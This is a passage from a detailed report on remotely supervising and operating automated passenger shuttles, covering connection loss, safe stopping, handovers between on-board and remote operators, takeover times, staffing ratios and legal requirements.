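Researchers also measure delay differently. Some report only the delay they added, while others report the total. Some measure only the video delay, while others include the delay in steering. Their standards for success differ too, from staying on a slalom course to keeping the same average speed. A delay limit is therefore useful only when given with the speed, task and method of measurement, and a shuttle service would have to test its own vehicle on its own route.

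### Noticing that the link has failed

A vehicle can't receive a warning over a broken connection, so it has to detect when messages stop arriving. The usual method is a heartbeat, a short message that the sender repeats at a fixed rate. *HALO* (2025), which describes safety software for driverless racing cars, explains how it works. The receiver records when the last heartbeat arrived and keeps comparing that time with the clock. If the gap exceeds a set limit, it stops the vehicle. Numbering the heartbeats also lets the receiver count the missing ones.

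Both ends of a link can react when messages stop arriving. In the research vehicle that *ZeloS* (2025) describes, the central computer stops all the drive modules if an important message does not arrive in time, and a drive module stops itself if it no longer receives commands. A separate system can cut the drive power. Both vehicles use these checks for communication between their own components, but the same principle works over a mobile network.

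The time limit is a compromise between stopping quickly and stopping too often. With UNICARagil's limit of 80 ms, a vehicle at 25 km/h would travel only about 0.6 metres before it began to stop, but the project had a private network for its demonstration. On a public network, switching base stations can interrupt the data for much longer, so such a strict limit might stop a shuttle repeatedly.

Heartbeats can also miss a dangerous fault, because they are so small that they may get through while the much larger video data is stuck in a queue. The connection then seems to work, but the operator sees a picture that is seconds old. The system therefore has to check the age of the pictures as well. Under the Swiss scheme, too much delay in either the video or the commands triggers a safe stop during remote driving.

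### Slowing down and using several networks

The vehicle can slow down before the delay becomes long enough to require a stop. If its designers allow it to travel at most one metre during the delay, its top speed is 30 km/h at 120 ms, 12 km/h at 300 ms and 7 km/h at 500 ms. German law calls this distance *Fahrtverzug*, or "travel delay". Shi and colleagues add that the vehicle can lower its maximum speed when other objects are close, which makes an emergency stop less likely.

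A second network reduces the risk of losing the connection altogether. Sending everything twice, as the vehicle in Modena did, uses twice the capacity. Each picture can instead be split between two phone companies' networks, but it is then incomplete until the slower network delivers its part. Fezeu and colleagues preferred to use one network at a time and switch when it became slow. In their example with T-Mobile and Verizon, this kept the delay below 100 ms except when capacity dropped too suddenly for the system to predict.

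None of these measures can guarantee a connection. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) therefore proposes that where a vehicle may be driven remotely should depend on how safely it can stop there if the connection deteriorates. A remote operator might then be allowed to drive a shuttle on a quiet side street but not on a tram line or a level crossing, however good the signal is.

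### Stopping without causing a collision

When the connection fails during remote driving, the simplest response is to brake hard at once. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025) show in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* that this can be dangerous because drivers behind can't see that the connection has failed, so they don't prepare to brake as they would for a red light or a pedestrian.

The researchers used drone recordings of ordinary traffic on a straight city street with a speed limit of 50 km/h. They took about 186,000 moments from these recordings when one vehicle was following another, and simulated what would happen if the front vehicle suddenly braked to a standstill. The table shows how often the vehicle behind hit it. Each range covers the results from two models of how the following driver would brake.

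| Following driver's reaction time | Front vehicle brakes at 3.4 m/s² | Front vehicle brakes at 1.7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 8–9% | 1% |
| 1.5 s | 27–47% | 6–7% |
| 2.0 s | 49–73% | 19–35% |
| 2.5 s | 65–86% | 37–83% |

These figures come from simulated cases that all began with another vehicle close behind. Many cases were consecutive frames from the same recording, and the following driver never braked harder than 3.4 m/s², so the figures do not predict how often real vehicles would crash. When both vehicles could brake at 6.5 m/s² and the driver reacted within a second, about 10% of the cases still ended in a collision. The Gothenburg tram accident shows that the danger is real, although a lost connection did not cause it.

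The more gently a vehicle brakes after losing its connection, the further it travels without a driver. Researchers in Munich have proposed a "free corridor" to address this problem. The operator's screen shows the path that the vehicle would follow if the connection failed, and the operator must drive so that this path is always clear. Brettin and colleagues point out that a long corridor may force the operator to drive very slowly, while a short one requires hard braking. Someone could also step into the corridor after the connection is lost.

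Low speed makes the problem much easier, because a shuttle braking gently at 1.7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop from 25 km/h but only 2.3 metres from 10 km/h. The vehicles in the simulation had no automation to take over, whereas a driverless shuttle has sensors that can still detect obstacles while it stops. But the remote operator is usually driving because the software could not handle the situation, so the shuttle may be unable to do more than stop.

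Rules on remote driving leave much of this unspecified. According to Brettin and colleagues, the German ordinance requires a system, separate from the automatic emergency brake, that can bring the vehicle to a safe state, but does not define what that system must be able to do. The UK Law Commission recognises that a vehicle stopping in its lane could be hit from behind, and leaves it to the developer to show that the system is safe enough.

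After a shuttle stops because it has lost its connection, the control centre may be unable to see or talk to the passengers, because the cabin cameras and intercom often use the same connection. An on-board operator could reassure them and drive the shuttle manually. Without an operator on board, the service needs a separate way to reach the passengers.

### Protecting the link against unauthorised commands

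A shuttle that accepts commands over a network must reject commands from anyone but its operator. Authentication lets the vehicle verify who sent a command, and encryption prevents outsiders from reading the data. The vehicle must also check that nobody altered the command on the way and that the command is recent, so that an attacker cannot record a genuine command and send it again later.

These protections can add delay. In Luxembourg, Testouri and colleagues connected the car and the operator through a virtual private network, which encrypts the traffic, and accepted somewhat slower communication. The Hungarian team avoided that delay by using a private mobile network.

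Of the 247 minimum requirements the Swiss project drew up for remote operation, 193 concerned cybersecurity. Specialists then simulated attacks on the Loxo delivery vehicle and its control station, but not on the shuttle. They attacked from outside the system, from inside it and with physical access, trying to break into the control station, take over the vehicle and find weaknesses in its design. Zumkehr and colleagues write that the tests covered 80 of the 193 requirements and demonstrated the system's resilience, but they do not report how each attempt turned out.

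Authentication can't help if an attacker gains control of a genuine operator's station, or if the operator makes a mistake. The vehicle therefore needs limits that no remote command can override. If it cannot exceed 6 km/h under remote driving and always brakes for a person in its path, a malicious or mistaken command can do much less harm.

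## Handing control over between the shuttle, the on-board operator and the remote operator

Even with a secure link, a shuttle needs rules about whose commands to follow. The automated driving system, the on-board operator or the remote operator may be driving it. It can also stand still in a minimal risk condition, with its brakes on and nobody driving. The shuttle usually stops in this condition before a remote operator takes over, whereas an on-board operator can often take over while it is moving.

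### The possible handovers

| Handover | Trigger | Confirmation | Responsible in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation to on-board operator | The operator sees a danger, or the shuttle cannot continue | The operator uses a control, and the display shows manual mode | The automation, until the operator's input takes effect |
| On-board operator to automation | The shuttle is past the obstacle | The operator presses restart, and the software accepts | The operator |
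| Automation to remote operator | The shuttle sends a request, or control centre staff notice a problem | The operator accepts, and the shuttle approves | The automation, which keeps the shuttle stationary |
| Remote operator to automation | The shuttle is past the obstacle | The operator requests automated driving, and the software confirms that it can continue | The remote operator |
| On-board operator to remote operator | The on-board operator asks for help | The remote operator states that they have control | The on-board operator |

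"Responsible" here means having to control the vehicle or keep it stationary. A court might assign liability differently. Wolf and colleagues deliberately leave liability out of their control centre framework.

Tesla's driverless taxis, which are cars rather than shuttles, have crashed after the safety monitor on board asked for remote help. Electrek (2026) reports that in July 2025 a monitor asked for support when the car would not move forward. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h). In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph (14 km/h).

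### A remote takeover step by step

The most detailed published sequence comes from Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*. They interviewed nine specialists with at least a year's experience of teleoperation. Each specialist filled in a template showing what the vehicle and the operator should do, five of them for remote driving and four for remote assistance. The researchers merged the answers into one process. For a shuttle behind a parked van, it would look like this:

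1. **Request.** The software recognises that it cannot continue and notifies the control centre.
2. **Minimal risk manoeuvre.** Meanwhile, the shuttle brings itself to a safe stop.
3. **Connection.** An operator receives the notification and connects to the shuttle.
4. **Assessment.** The operator works out why the shuttle stopped and what is around it, and takes over only if it has reached a safe state.
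5. **Choice of method.** The shuttle may offer several methods, such as remote driving or waypoints. The operator picks one, and the shuttle has to approve it.
6. **Control.** The operator gets the shuttle past the van.
7. **Return.** The software checks whether it can drive again. The operator then requests automated driving, the shuttle offers it, or the switch happens automatically.
8. **Monitoring.** The operator watches the shuttle drive itself and can still intervene.
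9. **Disconnection.** The operator and the shuttle end the connection.

The specialists agreed more on the early steps than on the later ones. They mentioned the notification and the minimal risk manoeuvre seven times each across the nine interviews, but mentioned the vehicle's approval of the takeover and the monitoring of the vehicle after it resumes automated driving only twice each. Wolf and Diermeyer caution that the specialists may have left out steps that seemed obvious to them.

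The choice of method affects how long the shuttle blocks the road. *Devising a High-Level Command Language for the Teleoperation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), based on interviews with 17 people experienced in teleoperation, argues that a command such as "continue" or "bypass" is much faster than steering. That is plausible for a single click, but the study did not measure the time. In the UNICARagil demonstration, using a path made with a mouse took longer overall than driving with a wheel. A short command also doesn't reduce the time the operator needs to understand the street before sending it.

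If the takeover fails, the shuttle stays where it is. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, if the network is too poor or no method works, the shuttle waits in a safe stop with its automation still active. If it has a defect, the remote operator switches the automation off and a colleague travels to the vehicle. Wolf and colleagues assume that the shuttle always reaches its safe stop without danger, but the Gothenburg tram collision shows that this is not guaranteed.

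### How much time there is

At 18 km/h, a shuttle covers 5 metres per second, so it reaches an obstacle 40 metres ahead in 8 seconds. A human has less time than that to take over, because the shuttle also needs room to brake. If it is to stop a distance s short of an obstacle at distance D, the time left before braking must begin is

t = (D − s − v² / (2a)) / v

With the Arma's 3-metre stopping margin and a gentle deceleration of 0.9 m/s², this gives 4.6 seconds. Braking at 2.5 m/s² extends the time to 6.4 seconds but is much rougher on standing passengers.

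The next table uses invented but reasonable times for an on-board operator who is watching the road and a remote operator who is busy with something else when the request arrives.

| Illustrative time | On-board operator | Remote operator |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem or request | 0.5 s | 2 s |
| Connecting to the shuttle | – | 3 s |
| Looking at the scene | 0.5 s | 5 s |
| Deciding and acting | 1 s | 3 s |
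| Delay in the network and vehicle | – | 0.5 s |
| Total | 2 s | 13.5 s |
| Distance travelled at 18 km/h | 10 m | 68 m |

The on-board operator can brake with 2.6 seconds to spare, but the remote operator's first command would take effect 5.5 seconds after the shuttle had hit the obstacle. A remote operator would need about 84 metres of warning to stop the shuttle gently, roughly twice the range of the Arma's lidars. The shuttle therefore has to stop by itself and wait for as long as the remote operator needs to assess the situation.

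### Measured takeover times

Most measurements of handovers come from people sitting in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) reviews these studies. It reports that the international standard defines takeover time as the interval between the takeover request and the start of manual driving, whereas the review ends the interval at the driver's first conscious input.

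| Source of the figure | Takeover or response time | Distance at 18 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Early recommendations, from expert drivers waiting to take over | 3–5 s | 15–25 m |
| UK government review of studies | 3–20 s | 15–100 m |
| Eriksson and Stanton, no urgency | 1.9–25.7 s | 10–129 m |

The early recommendations suit an attentive on-board operator best, and even that operator could need the whole 4.6 seconds. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) points out that the recommendations were averages for experts who had nothing to do but wait. The UK government review notes that people regain awareness of simple things quickly but take longer with more complex tasks.

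Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton's study, described in Claims Journal's *Secondary Tasks Delay Takeover Time in Automated Vehicles* (2017), had the widest range of takeover times because drivers could take over when they felt ready. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) says that designers should consider this range as well as the average. A shuttle that allowed only the average time would give slower operators too little time to take over.

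Takeover time also doesn't show that a person is ready, because it ends when they take control. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* cites eye-movement evidence that drivers need more time after that to notice all the relevant objects, such as a cyclist.

UNICARagil's taxi took an average of 35.7 seconds to switch from automated driving to remote control, which is the best available figure for remote operators. A shuttle at 18 km/h would travel almost 180 metres in that time. The illustration allows three seconds for connecting, which may therefore be optimistic. Wolf and colleagues write that developers still have to define and test how quickly a remote operator must respond.

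### Taking over while the shuttle moves

On-board operators can take over while the shuttle is moving because they already see the street and feel how the vehicle is moving. On 4 June 2021, a Navya shuttle was driving itself at about 16 km/h in Gothenburg when a pickup reversed out of a parking space into it. The safety driver stopped the shuttle manually, according to The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle*. Nobody was hurt.

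Stopping takes a single input, but an operator who switches to manual driving has to control speed and direction at once. In April 2026, the operator of an automated bus in the Japanese village of Yahiko switched to manual, and the bus mounted the pavement and injured two pedestrians. The Machine Record's *Yahiko Village autonomous bus Miko-pyon-go collided with two pedestrians in April 2026* summarises the draft report, presented in November, in which a review committee criticised the training for manual intervention and the vague division of roles between the village and its contractor. Operators should therefore stop the shuttle before driving it manually, where stopping is safe.

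Researchers have not settled whether a remote operator should ever take over while the shuttle is moving. Wolf and Diermeyer expect the handover to start from a standstill in most cases, and say that a seamless transfer without a minimal risk manoeuvre is unexplored. A seamless transfer would keep the shuttle from blocking the road or making drivers behind it brake. But if the operator has misunderstood the scene, the mistake affects the shuttle's driving immediately.

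One compromise is for the operator to connect early. In Wolf and colleagues' framework, the automation can request that an operator watch an uncertain situation while the vehicle keeps driving. This suits shuttles better than taxis, because a shuttle follows a fixed route and the company soon learns which junctions cause trouble. If a shuttle travelling at 18 km/h sends the request 100 metres before such a junction, the operator has 20 seconds, which covers the 13.5 seconds in the illustration and leaves time for a gentle stop. An early request does not help when a pedestrian steps out unexpectedly.

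Low speed also helps, because at about 9 km/h even 40 metres of warning would be just enough for the illustrative remote takeover. Tesla told regulators that its remote operators may control cars only below 10 mph (16 km/h), according to SelfDrivingCars360. This limit reduces the force of a collision, but it does not mean that Tesla hands over control while the car is moving. In the January 2026 crash, the operator took over after the automated system had stopped, according to the company's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

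Returning control to the software while the shuttle is moving is easier, since its sensors can keep tracking the surroundings while the human drives. One specialist in Wolf and Diermeyer's study suggested that a planned path could include a point where automated driving resumes by itself. The vehicle would first check that it was back on its original path, and the operator could still intervene.

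### Who should start the handover

A vehicle can request a handover as soon as its software recognises a problem, without anyone having to watch it. Wolf and colleagues prefer this to operators stepping in on their own initiative, citing Kalaiyarasan, Simpson and colleagues' *Remote operation of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021). But software cannot report a mistake it has not detected, as when Zhong and colleagues' shuttle crushed a traffic cone. People therefore also need to be able to start a handover.

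People who can step in sometimes do so needlessly. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to watch videos from simulated fleets of three to nine automated vehicles. They only had to spot vehicles that needed help and pass them on to another, imaginary operator. The screen showed how long each vehicle had been stationary, a message giving the reason, and a coloured border that normally turned amber after ten seconds.

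The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to call for help (correlation 0.83). More than half of the needless calls (54%) came while passengers were getting in or out, and those stops lasted 45 seconds on average. This matters for shuttles because they stop for passengers all day and may have to wait for someone to board with a wheelchair. Participants suggested showing video from inside the vehicle or sending updates on the passengers' progress.

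The vehicle's messages had the strongest influence on whether participants intervened. Participants intervened 92% of the time when the vehicle asked for help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. Trusting the messages works only if the software correctly detects when the vehicle needs help, and some of the simulated vehicles were stuck without asking for it.

Without the amber border, participants called for help more often, whether or not the vehicle needed it. The border apparently reassured them that the vehicle had detected the delay. Bogg and Birrell suggest sending a message when everything is normal and none when the vehicle is unsure, so that the operator knows to act when no message arrives. This could be risky in a real control centre, because a broken connection would also stop the messages. An explicit "unsure" message would be clearer.

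Late requests are harder to study because a record of requests does not show when the software should have sent one. A time limit can help by making the shuttle send a request automatically if it has made no progress for 30 seconds and has no known reason to wait. The limit would have to be longer at passenger stops.

Wolf and Diermeyer also leave open what should happen once the operator has connected. The operator could request control, or the vehicle could switch to teleoperation by itself and wait for commands. An automatic switch saves a step, but the vehicle might wait for commands from an operator who has not realised that they are in control.

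### When nobody has control

During a handover, there can be a period when neither the automation nor a human is driving. On 28 April 2025, an automated bus near the Osaka Expo site displayed an error. The driver switched to manual mode, let two passengers off and left the seat to fetch a phone and look up the instructions. The bus then rolled down a gentle slope into a concrete wall, according to The Machine Record's *An Osaka Metro autonomous EV bus rolled into a concrete wall*. The driver's absence may not have been the only cause, since the transport company investigated both operator error and a mechanical fault, and the bus's supplier later recalled 85 buses after a wider series of problems.

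The remedy is to make the brakes hold the vehicle whenever nobody is actively driving, as the Arma's brakes did when its operator let go of the hand-held controller. A shuttle could also apply its parking brake automatically when the mode changes or the doors open.

Remote handovers need an explicit acknowledgement as well. If the operator accepts control and the shuttle's reply gets lost in the network, the shuttle has switched to remote control while the operator is still waiting for confirmation. If the shuttle is stationary and stays braked until it receives a new driving command, the lost reply only causes a delay. If it is moving, the automation has to keep driving until that command arrives.

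An on-board operator who has asked for help should keep supervising the vehicle until the remote operator says "I have control", and should then confirm hearing this.

### When two parties give commands

A person and the software can also control a shuttle at the same time. In Gothenburg, light braking by the safety driver left the bus in autonomous mode, so the driver and the software both influenced its speed. A remote operator adds a third source of commands.

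A person on board does not always catch a remote driver's mistake. On 19 May 2026, a remote driver was reversing a Loxo test vehicle into a parking space in Bern when it touched a parked vehicle, although a safety driver was at the wheel. The Machine Record's *A remotely driven LOXO test vehicle touched a parked vehicle* reports damage but no injuries. A safety monitor was also at the wheel in both of Tesla's Austin crashes, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. It is unclear whether these people could have reacted in time. They may have assumed that the remote driver had seen the obstacle.

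Priority rules can settle most conflicts in advance. A sensible basic rule is that anyone with access to the controls can stop the shuttle, but only the party in control can make it move. In any other disagreement between the operators, the on-board operator should have priority because they see the street directly and without delay. The shuttle's own safety limits should take priority over both operators. In the German Aerospace Center's shuttle prototype, described in *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, remote operators cannot override the automation's safety mechanisms.

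A sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision, so an ordinary stop command should brake the shuttle smoothly, with a separate control for emergencies.

Two remote operators could also respond to the same request. The German prototype prevents this with an "Accept" button. Once an operator presses it, the request moves to a list of cases in progress that shows who is handling each one.

Steering needs an additional safeguard. If a shuttle has stopped with its front wheels turned left and the remote operator's steering wheel is centred, the first command could swing the front wheels straight. A motor can align the operator's wheel with the front wheels, or the shuttle can ignore steering commands until the two positions match. The remote-driving specialists in Wolf and Diermeyer's study rated a display of the steering angle at 1.6 out of 2 during both handovers, compared with 0.4 during automated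 driving.

### Mode confusion

Operators may be unsure who is driving or, if the software has several automated modes, which one is active. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023) warns that this confusion gives people wrong expectations of what the vehicle will do. An operator may wait for the automation to brake when it is off, or steer against it without realising it is on.

It can be hard to establish whether a shuttle was in automated or manual mode, even after an accident. On 27 February 2026, a shuttle bus run by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government hit the kerb of a median strip while carrying two passengers and a driver. The authorities could not say which mode it had been in, according to The Machine Record's *A Tokyo Metropolitan Government autonomous-function shuttle bus struck a median-strip curb*. The driver may well have known, so this does not prove that mode confusion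 caused the crash. But investigators cannot tell whether a handover went wrong without a record of whether the driver or the automated system was in control.

Tesla's crash reports have a similar problem. According to Electrek, Tesla's report on a later crash in Houston was the first to list a remote operator as the driver. All the others, including those on the two earlier remote-driving crashes, named an operator in the vehicle or left the field blank. For the January 2026 crash, Platform Aeronaut lists the automated driving system as "verified engaged", although according to the description a remote operator had taken over. Anyone who relied on these fields would attribute the crash to the wrong driver.

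The shuttle should therefore record and timestamp every request, acceptance and change of mode, and both operators' displays should show who has control. Wolf and Diermeyer's four remote-assistance specialists all considered it necessary to show the controlling party and the control method during teleoperation. The 36 mostly young people who tried the resulting display in an online test rated these items lower, at 1.5 and 1.3 out of 2, but they only clicked through a series of photographs, so they had little reason to worry about who was in control.

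The display turned from green to blue when the vehicle needed human input. Another version showed fewer items while the vehicle drove itself. Participants finished 16% faster with it, but they always used it second and in the same scenario, so practice may explain the difference. A third of them did not notice that the versions differed. Important mode changes should therefore come with a sound or require a response.

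### Understanding the scene after joining

A remote operator who joins after the shuttle has stopped has not seen what led to the stop. Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, writes that such an operator often begins with "zero prior awareness" and needs to watch for longer because the information is second-hand and of lower quality. For example, an on-board operator might remember that a child ran behind a parked van ten seconds earlier, while a remote operator who has just joined would see only the van.

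*Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites earlier research in which people watching by video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. The Tesla crashes fit this pattern, since remote operators hit fixed objects at low speed soon after taking over, but delay, poor camera coverage or a steering error could also explain them.

More camera views do not necessarily help remote operators. In one of Mutzenich's experiments, with 94 participants in the analysis, people understood driving videos less well when a rear view was added to the front view. In another, with 52 participants, people made faster and more accurate decisions with a virtual-reality headset than with a 360-degree video on a screen. These participants watched recorded videos, so the results do not show that a headset would make remote driving safer.

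A rear view is essential before a shuttle reverses and useful before it moves off. The German Aerospace Center's prototype normally spreads the front view across three screens. When there is a problem, the remote operator or the software can replace the outer two pictures with views from other cameras. A recording of the 15 seconds before the shuttle stopped would also help, because it could show a child running behind a van. The operator would have to watch it while the shuttle was stationary, then check the live picture again before moving off.

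### Returning control too soon

The shuttle may resume automated driving while the original hazard is still there, or with a new fault. Zhong and colleagues' shuttle, for example, swerved after a restart because its positioning had failed. If a remote operator restarted a shuttle in that state, the network delay would add to the time needed to stop it.

Under Wolf and colleagues' framework, the operator may release the shuttle only if it can continue automatically and the reason for the stop no longer exists. The German prototype enforces a similar check by disabling the "Give Clearance" button until the operator has ticked every condition on a list. But an operator may tick the boxes without looking, out of habit or hurry. The software should therefore itself check whatever it can measure, such as whether the doors are closed and the shuttle is near its stored path and pointing the right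 way. The operator can then judge what the software cannot, such as whether an approaching driver is really giving way.

Permission to restart should also expire. If it is valid for only two seconds and arrives after three, the shuttle stays where it is and the operator has to look again. After a restart, the operator should keep watching at least until the shuttle has passed the hazard and returned to its lane.

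## Taking the operator off the vehicle: staffing and permission

Before removing the on-board operator, the company running the shuttle has to decide who or what will do each part of the operator's job. Remote operators can take over some tasks. The automated driving system, staff near the route or passengers take on the rest, though some services drop some tasks entirely.

### Who does the work afterwards

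| On-board operator's task | Who can do it without staff on board |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The automated driving system; a remote operator only if already watching |
| Getting past an obstacle | A remote operator, or a local crew if the shuttle cannot leave its path |
| Ramps and wheelchairs | Automatic equipment or staff at the stops; otherwise nobody |
| Disputes and illness | A remote operator by intercom and cabin camera, who can call the police or an ambulance |
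| Evacuation | The passengers, following signs and spoken instructions |
| Police, firefighters and paramedics | A remote operator by telephone, then a local crew |
| Daily checks, minor repairs, towing | Depot staff and a local crew |

The emergency stop is the hardest to replace. An on-board operator can press the button for a danger that the sensors have missed. A remote operator can do so only while watching that shuttle, and the command arrives late. According to Tamminen, passengers in Tampere can use an emergency call system, and the monitoring centre has a continuous audio and video connection to the cabin. This is useful when someone falls ill, but a passenger needs much longer to explain a danger to the monitoring centre than an on-board operator needs to press the stop button.

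Wheelchair users may lose the service if there is no operator on board. The Tampere buses have room for prams but no ramp or wheelchair space, according to Kaleva, so the city did not have to replace any help for wheelchair users when the safety driver left. An automatic ramp would not be enough, because passengers in Zhong and colleagues' pilot also struggled to fasten the hooks that hold a wheelchair in place.

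In a dispute between passengers, a remote operator can speak to the person making threats, stop the shuttle and open the doors, but cannot step between them. The London Assembly Transport Committee's inquiry into planned driverless passenger services, *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers during an assault, a medical emergency or coercion. It also heard of poorly coordinated encounters between driverless vehicles and the emergency services. Most of its evidence concerns taxi-like cars, whereas a shuttle can carry a dozen strangers in one cabin.

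In an evacuation, the remote operator can tell people to get out and where to stand, but can't carry anyone out. Firefighters who arrive at a smoking shuttle need to know that it will not drive off. Someone at the control centre has to answer their call, confirm that the automation is off and stay on the line. This may take far longer than guiding a shuttle round a van.

### What the British comparison of roles found

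The most systematic list of these tasks comes from Kalaiyarasan and colleagues, who studied British trials of automated vehicles, not only shuttles. Those trials usually had two people in the vehicle. A safety driver watched the road and intervened, while a test assistant watched the software's displays and reported anything unusual. The researchers compiled both roles' duties from several countries' trial guidelines, from job descriptions and from 17 interviews, mostly with people in the UK. They then used the interviews to work out which duties a remote operator could take on.

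They divide the remote role into "remote control" and "remote assistance". A person in remote control continually oversees the vehicle and can stop or drive it. Remote assistance includes looking after passengers as well as advising the vehicle.

| Responsibility | Safety driver | Test assistant | Remote assistance | Remote control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay alert and ready to intervene | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
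| Take full control in danger | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Press the emergency stop | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Look after passengers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deal with emergency services and the public | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Carry out repairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Neither kind of remote operator does everything the safety driver did. To cover all those tasks, a company needs both kinds, plus someone who can bring tools to the vehicle.

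Remote control requires constant attention to one vehicle, so it doesn't reduce staffing. A company that wants one person to look after many shuttles has to use remote assistance instead, which leaves no human responsible for pressing the emergency stop. Kalaiyarasan and colleagues accept this because they think a late answer from an assistant should never cause harm. The shuttle must then always be able to reach a safe state without help. They still suggest training assistants to stop the vehicle in an emergency, which is sensible because an assistant may happen to be watching.

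These proposals come from documents and interviews, and nobody tested whether remote staff could carry them out. The researchers recommended that, in early trials, a safety driver or a person within sight of the vehicle should be able to take control or stop it. They also called for separate limits on remote operators' working hours, because the right limits may differ from those for a driver.

### Ten shuttles and one remote operator

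Suppose that one remote operator looks after ten shuttles, and that each needs help once every two hours for three minutes. The operator receives five requests an hour, which take 15 minutes to handle. The share of time spent on them is

ρ = n × r × h = 10 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25

where n is the number of shuttles, r is the number of requests per shuttle per hour and h is the time per request in hours. The operator is busy for 25% of the time, which seems to leave plenty of room for more shuttles.

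If requests arrive at random, a quarter of them come while the operator is busy with another shuttle. The simplest queueing model also assumes that handling times vary randomly around their average. A request that has to wait then waits h / (1 − ρ) on average, or four minutes, where h is the average handling time and ρ is the fraction of time the operator is busy.

| Shuttles per operator | Operator busy | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
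|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 25% | 4 min | 7% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 6 min | 22% |
| 30 | 75% | 75% | 12 min | 49% |

With 40 shuttles, the operator would be busy all the time and the queue would keep growing. The model somewhat overestimates waits for large fleets because it doesn't account for the fact that a shuttle already waiting can't send another request. Correcting for this shortens the average wait with 30 shuttles from 12 minutes to 8, but makes little difference with ten.

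Ten shuttles would generate about 50 requests in a ten-hour day. Twelve or thirteen of these would have to wait, three or four of them for more than five minutes, perhaps while the shuttle blocks a lane. If two operators share 20 shuttles, each is still busy 25% of the time, but only 10% of requests have to wait, and those wait two minutes on average. A large control centre can therefore answer requests faster than several small ones with the same number of staff per shuttle.

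The model's biggest weakness is its assumption that requests are independent. Heavy snow, a closed street or a network fault can stop every shuttle on a line at once. If all ten need help in the same minute, the last waits 27 minutes. A service needs extra staff for such days, or permission to leave the shuttles where they are.

The result also depends on how often the shuttles need help, and once every two hours is an optimistic guess. The HEAT shuttles in Hamburg needed 6.4 interventions an hour. Three minutes per intervention is a more reasonable guess, given that UNICARagil's taxi needed more than a minute and a half to switch to remote control and pass one construction site. At three minutes each, the interventions for one HEAT shuttle would take up 32% of a remote operator's time, and those for three would take up nearly all of it.

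If the operator of ten shuttles also checks each one for three seconds every minute, monitoring takes half of the operator's time. Together with the requests, this keeps the operator busy 75% of the time. The checks also stop whenever a request comes in, because the operator has to concentrate on one shuttle. During a three-minute request, another shuttle travelling at 18 km/h covers 900 metres unobserved. If someone must always be watching, the control centre needs a second person, however rare the requests are.

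### The dispute over thirty vehicles per operator

Bogg and Birrell's fleet experiment tested only the monitoring part of the job, since participants handed any vehicle in trouble to someone else. They watched each of the four fleets, which ranged from three to nine vehicles, for 15 minutes on a single 50-inch screen.

The vehicles had many more problems than a useful service could tolerate. About every ten minutes, each one made a stop that might need an operator's help, lasting 51 seconds on average. With nine vehicles, that makes 54 such stops an hour, compared with five requests an hour in the example above. The experiment therefore tested how people cope with frequent events over a short time, not whether they can stay alert through an eight-hour shift in which little happens. The paper does not give a safe fleet size, and its largest fleet was less than a third of the size some companies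 have in mind.

In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review from Coventry University, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) criticise those companies. They write that much research and many commercial plans rest on the "optimistic premise" that remote operators can easily replace the safety staff on board. Some business models have one remote operator supervising more than 30 vehicles. The researchers argue that the remote job is fundamentally different from the one in the vehicle. Delay, unreliable connections and divided attention make remote operators understand the situation less well, work harder and have less chance of intervening in time. The researchers conclude that the industry should ask under what conditions remote operation is appropriate, and that some remote roles should be restricted or avoided.

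Two of the review's four authors also ran the fleet experiment, so the two publications are not independent. The review covers automated vehicles in general, but the objection to divided attention applies to shuttles too, even though their low speed makes a slow response less dangerous. A simple calculation supports the objection. For one operator to be busy only 25% of the time with 30 shuttles, each shuttle could need three minutes of help no more than once every six hours.

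Developers reply that the purpose of moving the operator off the vehicle is to share one operator among several vehicles. Sustainable Bus' *Norwegian authority approves driverless Karsan e-Atak operation without safety driver* quotes Olav Madland, head of Applied Autonomy, which makes the control-centre software for the Stavanger bus. He says the software allows one remote operator "to support and oversee multiple vehicles simultaneously". In his view, this removes the main obstacle to expanding public transport, cuts costs and keeps routes running where companies can no longer recruit drivers.

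The recruitment argument matters because a village that can't find a bus driver may otherwise have no bus. But Madland has a product to sell, and he doesn't give a number of vehicles or answer the point about attention. Developers' best answer to that point is that the vehicle signals when it needs help, so nobody needs to watch 30 screens. This works only if the software detects when the vehicle is in trouble.

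The leaders of the Swiss remote-operation study take a position between the two. They told Sauvain that one person can monitor several vehicles but can assist or drive only one at a time. They expect bottlenecks as fleets grow, and recommend separate roles for dispatchers and remote operators, rules for prioritizing requests, and reserve staff for busy periods. They also think AI could help by ranking requests by risk.

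### What the law requires

International law largely lets each country decide on staffing. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Under an article added in 2022, a vehicle counts as meeting this requirement if it uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules and laws on its operation.

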